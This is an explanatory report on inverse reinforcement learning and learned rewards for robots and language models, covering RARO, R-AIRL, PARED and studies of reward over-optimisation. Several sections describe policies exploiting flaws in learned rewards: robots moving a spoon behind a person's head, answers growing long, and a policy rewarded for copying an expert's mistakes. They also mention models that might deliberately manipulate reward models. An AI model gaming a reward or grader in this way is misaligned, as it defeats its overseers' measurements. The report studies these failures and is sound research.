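Other recent work on robots has reduced what the learner has to infer. Methods from Li et al. and Song et al. both worked on real hardware, but they relied on a definite goal or better demonstrations rather than a general method for inferring what the operator wanted.

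### The same demonstrator, with a larger network

Larger networks changed how methods represent the reward much more than how they model the demonstrator. Guided cost learning, AIRL and IQ-Learn all keep the maximum entropy model, in which people pursue the reward nearly optimally apart from random lapses. GAIL doesn't need that assumption because it reproduces the lapses too. If the driver takes the lane because of an out-of-date map, all four methods learn to take it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) notes that imitation learning is not generally intended to outperform the demonstrator, and treats methods that try to as exceptions.

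A more flexible reward also makes the ambiguity worse, because a large network can express far more of the reward functions that fit the behaviour than a learner with 22 hand-picked features can. Finn and colleagues tried to learn rewards directly from camera pixels and failed because the demonstrations did not constrain the reward enough.

When several rewards fit the data, a method needs some other basis for choosing among them. Finn and colleagues favoured rewards that rise steadily during a demonstration, which suits pouring almonds but not a task that requires a detour. In IQ-Learn, the function φ favours moderate rewards. In GRACE, the language model favours rewards it predicts a programmer would write. GRACE's preference may be the most useful, since a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. It is also the hardest to examine, because nobody wrote the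 preference down.

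## What does inverse reinforcement learning add to the training of language models?

Inverse reinforcement learning lets a language model learn from its own attempts when the only data are examples of good answers. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models trained this way usually did better than models that simply copied the same examples, and usually worse than models trained with a verifier. None of these tests shows a model outperforming whoever wrote the examples. Most of the methods are unlikely to produce such a model, because they reward answers that are hard to distinguish from the demonstrator's.

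### Writing as a series of choices

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Choosing a token only adds it to the text, so the learner can't be wrong about the transitions. The difficulty is the number of choices. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. That allows about $10^{51}$ different texts of only ten tokens.

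A demonstration is a prompt paired with a good answer. Zeng and colleagues note that human experts typically write the answers, but strong language models sometimes do.

The standard way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model to make each token of the expert's answer more probable, given the prompt and the expert's earlier tokens. SFT copies the expert directly and uses no reward. During training the model always continues the expert's text, but in use it continues its own, so SFT does not train it to recover from its own mistakes.

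### Reading a reward from the copy

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that SFT is also a form of IRL. They start from IQ-Learn, which learns action values $Q$ that determine both a policy and a reward. A language model already computes a number for every possible next token and turns these numbers into probabilities by the exponential rule, so they can serve as $Q$ values. If there is no discounting, and without the function φ that limits the reward in IQ-Learn, the objective for an answer of $H$ tokens is

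$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_0).$$

The log-probability of a token is $Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$. Substituting this into the sum makes the $V$ terms cancel in pairs. Since the value of a finished text is zero, only $\sum_t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ remains, which is what SFT maximises. The fine-tuned model therefore implies a reward for every token:

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1}).$$

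This differs from the log-probability only by potential shaping, so the two have the same optimal policies.

The equivalence reveals less about what the demonstrator wants than it may seem to. In IQ-Learn, only φ favoured one reward over the others that explain the same behaviour, and this version omits φ. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy, but their proof requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, which the equivalence lacks. The proof also assumes that the policy matches the demonstrator exactly at the solution. Under that assumption, its equations select the reward that minimises the penalty, regardless of who the demonstrator was.

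The log-probabilities also make a poor reward in practice. They are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total and the shortest answers win. Li and colleagues fix this by subtracting the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s).$$

A token whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second half of fine-tuning gets a reward of ln 2, about 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1 gets about −0.69. This reward pushes the model further in the direction it was already moving. Brown and colleagues extrapolated in a similar way from a partly trained agent's attempts, ranked by when it made them. However, this is no longer the reward in the theorem, because subtracting another model's log-probabilities can change which answer is best.

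Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 answers written by language models, then trained them further with this reward on the same prompts. On three sets of test prompts, GPT-4o preferred the further-trained model to the SFT model 55–67% of the time, with ties counting as half. The method also beat two other methods that used the same demonstrations, by 1 to 10 percentage points. Without the subtraction, the win rate was only 40–51%, so the gain depends on a step that the theory doesn't justify.

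### Training a reward and a policy in turn

Other methods learn an explicit reward. Suppose that reinforcement learning maximises the reward minus a penalty of strength λ for departing from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for answering a question $q$ is then

$$\pi(a\mid q)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)\,e^{r(a,q)/\lambda},$$

where $a$ is now a whole answer. This is the Boltzmann rule, weighted by how likely the starting model was to give each answer. Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations under this rule gives the same kind of gradient as in maximum entropy IRL, so training repeats three steps:

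1. The model answers a batch of questions.
2. The learner updates the reward to favour the expert's answers over the model's.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the model to earn more of the new reward.

Zeng and colleagues point out that this likelihood assumes a complete list of the answers the demonstrator could have given. The model's own answers stand in for that list.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, explain why this is useful for models that reason before they answer. Demonstrations often contain only the answer, so SFT can't copy the reasoning behind it. Computing the total probability of the expert's answer would require summing over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. With a learned reward, the model can try out its own reasoning, and the reward needs to score only the answer.

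*Imitating language via scalable inverse reinforcement learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) was an early step, studying IRL as an alternative to SFT. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) was another. According to *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), the derivation in *Inverse-RLignment* supports alternating updates, but the experiments used a fixed reward. Sun and van der Schaar trained a classifier to separate a fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's, then used it to pick the best of several answers. They compared two models, rather than a model with an expert, to keep the classifier from simply recognising who wrote a text.

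### A critic that compares two answers

RARO, a method from Cai and colleagues, runs the alternating updates in full. Its critic compares the expert's and the policy's answers to the same question, and either picks one as the expert's or returns a tie. The simplest critic would judge whether the expert wrote a single answer, but as the policy improved, it would be reduced to guessing and the reward would become noise.

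The policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The critic receives 1 for picking the expert's answer and, on the mathematical tasks, 0.55 for a tie. A guess yields 0.5 on average, so the critic should declare a tie unless its confidence is above 55%. One language model plays both roles and reasons before each answer or verdict. Half of the critic's training pairs come from earlier rounds. When Cai and colleagues left these out, the policy seemed to cycle through tricks that the critic no longer detected, and training collapsed.

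The RARO experiments used Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. For poetry, the score is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to a published human one.

| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | Trained with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
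| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO beat SFT every time, but the margin probably overstates what IRL contributes, because the SFT models learned to give the expert's answer without reasoning. On Countdown they scored 40.7% however many tokens they could use, while RARO's score rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. DeepMath comes with worked solutions, which the SFT models could have learned to copy, but Cai and colleagues discarded them because RARO isn't designed to use them. They also tried SFT on explanations that the untrained model had written for the expert's answers, which reached 48.6% on DeepMath with the largest model, still well below RARO. The best result without a verifier, apart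 from RARO's, was 49.3%, from a method that rewards reasoning for making the expert's answer more probable.

On DeepMath, the expert's answers are the same reference answers that a verifier would check against, so RARO removes the need for a verifier but not for an answer key. Poetry has no answer key, which makes it a better test of what the method is for. RARO's improvement there is large, but it depends on the judgments of a single language model. Both the policy's and the critic's rewards also oscillated during training.

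The critic is also useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the largest model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to pick one in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. The critic had no expert answer for comparison, so its choices must have depended on something about the mathematics.

### Scoring the reasoning

When demonstrations include the expert's reasoning, a learner can try to score each step. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) does this with R-AIRL, an adaptation of adversarial IRL in which a critic estimates, at each token, the probability that the reasoning so far is good.

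A critic trained to tell the expert's text from the model's could succeed by learning the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues make this harder by labelling as good both the expert's reasoning and any of the model's attempts that reach the same final answer. They label as bad the model's other attempts and copies of the expert's reasoning with errors added, such as altered numbers or flipped signs.

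They tried scoring every token, every fifteenth token and only the last token. The table gives accuracy for scoring only the last token, which was the most stable method. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and MedReason contains questions from medical exams.

| Test | Model | SFT | R-AIRL | Trained with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
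| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

The gains on GSM8K are large, but those on the other two tests are within the margin of error. The comparison also omits the models before this training, when they could already follow instructions. SFT can make such models slightly worse, and it seems to have done so for the two larger models that Cai and colleagues trained on DeepMath answers. R-AIRL may therefore lead partly because SFT made the models worse.

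R-AIRL relies heavily on comparing the model's final answer with the expert's. In a test with a smaller model on GSM8K, accuracy was 56% with this comparison and 31% when the critic learned only to separate the expert's text from the model's. A verifier for arithmetic problems makes the same comparison, so R-AIRL is closer to training with a verifier than its description suggests. The method would be hard to apply to tasks such as writing poetry, where two good answers rarely match.

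R-AIRL scores each step of a solution, which a verifier of final answers can't do. Fanconi and colleagues put a single error into a correct solution and checked where the critic's score dropped most sharply. With Llama3.1-8B, the largest drop was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. But the critic had trained on the same kinds of error, altered numbers and swapped operators, so this doesn't show that it would find a subtler mistake. Scoring every token also made training less reliable, and Qwen2.5-7B trained this way reached only 38.4% on GSM8K.

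### Eight features instead of a neural network

Both of these critics are language models, and it is hard to find out what they reward. Wiliński and colleagues instead use features like the hand-picked ones of early IRL. Their method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the length, and how much of the answer belongs to each of several topics. Another language model supplies the first two.

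A logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's answers. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the regression's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. The regression has 44 weights and an intercept, few enough for a person to read. Wiliński and colleagues fitted one reward for adult users and another for children, and trained a single model to serve both.

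The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the trained model to the original Qwen2.5-3B, excluding ties. "Scores only" means reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without using the demonstrations to set the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats each demonstration as preferable to the model's own answer.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
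|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Scores only | 72.4% | – |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| SFT, then scores only | 73.8% | – |

PARED works best after SFT, when it adds about seven points, or by itself when demonstrations are scarce. Its lead over DPO is within the margin of error. After SFT, it did much better than the scores alone, which suggests that the demonstrations helped show how much helpfulness, harmlessness and length each audience needs. With Gemma 3-4B, however, the scores alone won 75.9% of the time, and PARED after SFT won 61.8%.

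Reading the weights helped the researchers find a fault. In one experiment, they fitted the reward once and left it fixed. The weights on length were positive, and the model's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, an expert's answer received a higher reward than the model's in only about 8% of pairs, yet the model's win rate was 58.1%, compared with 85.8% when the researchers kept refitting the reward. Removing length from the features prevented the problem and, without any SFT, raised PARED's win rate from 72.1% to 84.6%. The choice of features is again a normative assumption, and here leaving out length helped almost as much as adding the SFT stage.

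### Beyond the demonstrators, or closer to them?

All of these results compare a trained model with other models trained on similar data, or with an earlier version of itself. Whether any model outperformed its demonstrators depends on who the demonstrators were.

GPT-5 wrote the Countdown demonstrations, and Cai and colleagues discarded every problem it couldn't solve, so its accuracy on the rest is 100%, compared with 54.4% for RARO. The DeepMath demonstrations are reference answers that also define what counts as correct, so no model could beat them. People wrote the poetry demonstrations, and GPT-5 chose RARO's poem only a quarter of the time. People also wrote the GSM8K solutions, while language models wrote the reasoning for MMLU-Pro and MedReason. These tests also score a model against an answer key. Despite the title of the PARED paper, its demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.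 Wiliński and colleagues measured success against the untrained model, and Li and colleagues compared their models with SFT. The evidence therefore shows a useful form of imitation, in which small models get more out of the work of better demonstrators.

A critic that learns to recognise the expert may even prevent the policy from surpassing the expert. Suppose an expert gets 80% of answers right and the policy has learned to get all of them right. Every wrong answer the critic sees now comes from the expert, so a critic that can tell right from wrong learns to treat mistakes as a sign of the expert. The policy then gets more reward by making some mistakes. The policy and critic reach equilibrium when the policy is also right 80% of the time, just as GAIL reproduces the driver who takes the lane one morning in five. In Countdown the expert was always right, so the same incentive pushed the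 policy towards perfect accuracy.

Real training stops short of this balance, and some designs weaken the pull toward the expert's behaviour. R-AIRL always includes corrupted reasoning among its bad examples, so its critic still learns to penalise errors when the policy makes none. If the expert's mistakes are scattered, the critic could learn a general preference for correct reasoning, and the policy could then outperform the expert. But if the expert makes the same mistake on every problem of a certain kind, R-AIRL labels the mistaken answer as good and the correct one as bad. Li and colleagues' reward extrapolates from the course of training, so it could also lead a model to outperform its demonstrator, but the method has no way to check whether going further in that direction is still an improvement.

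A simple first test would be to give RARO's Countdown model the problems that GPT-5 failed to solve. A fuller experiment would leave the demonstrator's mistakes in the training data and use a verifier only for the final scoring. Kim and colleagues' arithmetic test used flawed demonstrators but measured only how a model scored answers. Suppose a Countdown demonstrator solves 60% of problems and makes scattered errors on the rest. If a model trained by IRL solved 80% of new problems, it would have outperformed its demonstrator. To attribute the improvement to the learned reward, the researchers would also need to show that the model couldn't do this before training, and that a majority vote over an SFT model's answers didn't do as well.

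Repeating the experiment with a demonstrator who makes a systematic error would be a harder test. For example, a demonstrator who works strictly from left to right, given 1, 3, 8 and 2, might write 1 + 3 + 8 × 2 and believe that it makes 24. It makes 20, and the correct answer is (1 + 3 + 8) × 2. A learner that had inferred the goal would add the brackets, but a critic trained to recognise this demonstrator would mark the correct answer down because the demonstrator never uses brackets.

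## Does a learned reward stay reliable when it is optimised beyond the demonstrations?

A learned reward often becomes unreliable when a policy optimises it far beyond the behaviour in the training data. To surpass the demonstrator, a policy has to do things the demonstrator never did, which leads it into situations where the learner had little or no data. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it favours situations with high predicted reward, which include both good situations and ones the reward model overestimates. Such overestimates can occur even when the learner's model of the human is correct.

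### Accurate on the test set, wrong about the goal

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated robots that reach for a target with a jointed arm, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program compared pairs of trajectories using the true reward, so the labels contained no human error. A reward model learned from 52,326 of these comparisons, and a policy was then trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the learned reward.

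| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward | Learned reward of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the worse policy earned more of the learned reward in every task. Reinforcement learning had therefore successfully optimised the learned reward, and the fault was in the reward itself.

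In nearly all the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the further back it was, the closer it usually was to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward moving back, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the joints happened to move slightly faster in good trajectories, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The comparisons didn't distinguish the real goal from something that accompanied it, just as the warehouse ranking could be explained equally well by progress or by collisions. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion. It compares this to a video game in which the coin is always on the right and the agent learns to run right instead of looking for the coin.

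Feeding success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set, but scratching success never exceeded 1.3%. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching. Scratching improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched correctly, but this meant a person had already worked out the difficult part of the reward. On a simpler task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on running speed, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 comparisons.

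### Why a small average error can be expensive

The condition for beating a demonstrator with D-REX assumed that the learned reward was nearly right in every state. Training controls only the average error over the data. Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the training data at each state-action pair, and $d_\pi(s,a)$ the share of its time that the new policy spends there. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}|\hat r - r| \;\le\; \max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{D(s,a)}\;\,\mathbb{E}_{D}|\hat r - r|.$$

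The ratio is large if the policy spends much of its time in situations that were rare in the data, and infinite if it visits any that were absent.

Suppose one in every 1,000 recorded steps of the commute is in the lane, and the learned reward is right everywhere else but gives the lane 2.5 instead of −2.5, so its average error is 0.005. Under this reward the lane route is worth −1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 1, compared with −2 for the main road. The learner therefore takes the lane every morning and actually gets −3, the worst result possible on these roads. If the lane were ten times rarer in the data, the average error would fall to 0.0005, but the learner would still get −3.

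Tien and colleagues measured a similar mismatch when they compared learned rewards with the true one, using a distance that ignores scale and potential shaping. In the feeding task, a reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data than one trained on clean labels (0.136 compared with 0.165). On the states that policies reached during reinforcement learning, the model trained on clean labels was closer (0.130 compared with 0.164). A larger reward network likewise looked better than a smaller one on the training data but worse on the states reached later. The reward model with the lower test error can therefore be the worse one to optimise.

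Better statistical methods solve part of this problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail even when the estimated reward converges to the true one. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds if the data meet a coverage condition. Roughly, the comparisons must include enough of what a good policy would do, and comparisons between flawed demonstrations may not.

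### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring how far optimisation can go before it does harm would take a huge number of judgements if people were the judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised for the proxies' scores while tracking the gold score.

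They optimised against the proxy in two ways: best-of-$n$ sampling, which means generating $n$ answers with a language model and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and training the language model on the proxy by reinforcement learning. For both, they measured the distance $d$ from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing among 60,000 answers gives a divergence of about 10 and a $d$ of about 3.2.

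The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$ and is back to zero at $d = 10$, no better than before optimisation. (These values are for illustration, since reaching $d = 5$ by best-of-$n$ would take about 200 billion answers.) For reinforcement learning the curve was $d(a - b\log d)$, with its own constants. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it held.

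The gold score can fall only if the proxy's errors grow as answers become less like the training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, and the proxy may go on rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error isn't enough to cause a fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, and the gold score and noise both follow a bell curve, selecting on the proxy still raises the gold score, by half as much as the proxy predicts.

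Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked higher. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

These curves do not measure any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

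### Newer models, the same limit

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, built on Qwen3. They asked how the highest achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. In their theoretical model, answers have independent true rewards that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. If the divergence is at most $K$, the improvement over the starting policy is at most

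$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $M$ comes from a counting argument. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, so with $p$ = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the improvement can't exceed 4.2σ however far the policy moves. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.7σ.

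Aouad and colleagues varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached by selecting among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the predicted formula explained 99.2% of the variation. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth proportional to $M$ explained only 57.1%. The close fit is somewhat surprising, since the theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train policies, and their judge was again a model.

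Other studies suggest that the gold score's peak isn't always a reliable warning. *CriticHack* (2026) examines learned visual rewards for robots and describes cases in which one type of failure becomes more common while the success rate rises, so monitoring for a fall in overall performance would miss it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward need not produce a peak, since one that overrates every answer equally still ranks them correctly. The effect depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects. In one case it cites, a revised prompt raised a score for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking vocabulary, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

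Reward models also still favour superficial features. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites evidence that they give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted answers. Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that more reasoning doesn't necessarily make them more robust to over-optimisation. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

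### Staying close to the starting policy

The usual remedy is a penalty, already used in language-model training, equal to λ times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors. The penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

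Limiting the policy's divergence from its starting point also limits how much it can improve, even if the reward is perfect. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that if the starting policy's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a policy within KL divergence $K$ of it can improve the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. An improvement of 2σ needs a divergence of at least 2, and 5σ needs at least 12.5. The starting policy is usually a copy of the demonstrators, so this bound limits how far the learner can surpass them.

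The penalty can stop the learner from improving on the drivers with the out-of-date map. Suppose they take the main road on one morning in 1,000, perhaps by accident. A policy that always takes it has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9, from theirs. The main road's reward is higher by 1, but with λ = 0.5 the best policy under the penalty takes it on only 0.7% of mornings. To use the main road more often than the lane, the learner needs λ below 0.145. But with a penalty that weak, the learner would also favour the main road if the reward difference of 1 were a mistake. If the drivers never take the main road, the divergence is infinite, and the learner will never take it under any penalty of this kind.

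The experimental evidence for the penalty is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Tien and colleagues trained a network to estimate how far their robots had diverged from the training data, and penalised them for it. Performance got worse because the policy could now exploit that network's errors too.

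A small divergence can also be dangerous when the reward model makes extreme errors. Suppose the starting policy gives some useless answer with probability one in a million, and the reward model scores it at 10,000. Raising its probability to 1% produces a KL divergence of only about 0.08 but adds 100 to the average learned reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger.

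Aouad and colleagues recommend raising the limit on divergence in line with $\log(pM)$, since a tighter limit wastes data and a looser one risks over-optimisation. Going much further than the demonstrators therefore requires more information as well as a looser limit.

### New judgements during training

Fresh comparisons supply that information where it is needed, because people judge what the policy does now. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict that splitting training over a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by $b\,d\log k$ compared with a single stage. Going from one stage to two would then help as much as going from four to eight. The prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same at every stage and that the stages' distances sum to $d$.

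*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimisation.

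The robots were harder to correct. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the earlier data, and continued training. The reward model's test error remained very low, but the policy remained poor. They call this experiment preliminary, and a better choice of comparisons might have worked. But it shows that adding the policy's own behaviour to the data isn't always enough, even when the judge makes no mistakes.

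*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. It proposes updating the reward model during training using the policy's internal activations, which differed noticeably between over-optimised and normal answers. But unusual activations show only that the policy is doing something new, which would also be true if it were surpassing its demonstrators.

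### Keeping many rewards and checking the bad cases

A learner can also keep all the reward functions that fit the data and check whether they score a new policy similarly. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) made this practical for Atari games with Bayesian REX, a version of T-REX that outputs a probability distribution over reward functions.

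The method first trains a network on the ranked demonstrations and on side tasks, such as predicting the next frame. It then freezes everything except the last layer, so the reward is a weighted sum of 64 learned features. The learner adds up each demonstration's features once, and testing a new set of weights against the ranking then takes only a few multiplications and no planning. A laptop generated 100,000 plausible reward functions in about five minutes, whereas ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed over ten hours of training for each one.

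Policies trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games tested. To assess how risky a policy is, the learner computes the policy's return under every sampled reward, then calculates the 5th percentile of those returns as well as the mean.

| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
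| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained policy after two new rankings | 606.8 | 289.1 | 401 |
| Breakout, never releases the ball, after two new rankings | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing keeps the game running until it times out, so even a small positive reward at each step adds up to a high return. This policy ranks first by mean return, but its low 5th percentile reveals the problem. But in Breakout, the 5th percentile ranks a policy that never plays above one that scores 401. The best demonstration scored only 32 and never reached the upper bricks, so the ranked demonstrations left open the possibility that hitting them was bad. Adding one game by each policy to the ranking, with the high-scoring game above all the demonstrations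 and the idle game below them, corrected both estimates.

Brown and colleagues used the 5th percentile only to evaluate policies, not to train them. The distribution also covers only the last layer's weights, so if the frozen features omit something important, all the sampled rewards omit it too. A common alternative is to train several complete reward models and combine their scores. According to *PIRA* (2025), such ensembles provide partial robustness.

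### A written reward as evidence

Rewards that people write by hand can fail in new situations too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward $\tilde w$ that produces good behaviour in the environment $\tilde M$ they had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

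where $w^*$ holds the true reward weights and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in that environment. This is the Boltzmann model again, with the choice of a reward function in place of an action. One way to approximate the inference is to run the robot on the written reward in the original environment, treat its behaviour as a set of demonstrations, and apply maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

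Suppose a designer tests a warehouse robot on dry floors and writes a reward of 1 per unit of progress, with no mention of wet floors. Any weight on wet floors would have produced the same behaviour in the test, so the robot can't infer that they are harmless. If the weight could be anywhere from −10 to 10, a route with progress of 10 and one wet step is worth between 0 and 20, while a dry route with progress of 8 is worth exactly 8. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the dry route, but one that follows the written reward takes the wet route.

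Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grids where the designer had considered dirt, grass and a target, but not lava. The test maps were 5% lava, and robots that used the inferred distribution over rewards entered it less often than robots that followed the written reward. The method also worked when the robot had no "lava" input and received only 50 raw measurements per square. It worked less well when the written reward relied on a classifier that had to label lava as one of the familiar terrains.

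The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a pot of gold. The worst case also depends on where the analyst sets zero. If the analyst assigns zero to one option under every reward, the robot picks that option unless the alternative is better under all of them. The method also requires a reward that is a weighted sum of features and a planner that can run many times during inference. It assumes that the designer's errors are random, which is false if the designer consistently forgets one kind of hazard.

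Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to doing better. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines the rewards as independent evidence of what the designer wants. If one of those environments has a wet floor, the robot can learn whether to cross it. A robot that only plans cautiously will keep taking the dry route, even if the wet floor is safe.
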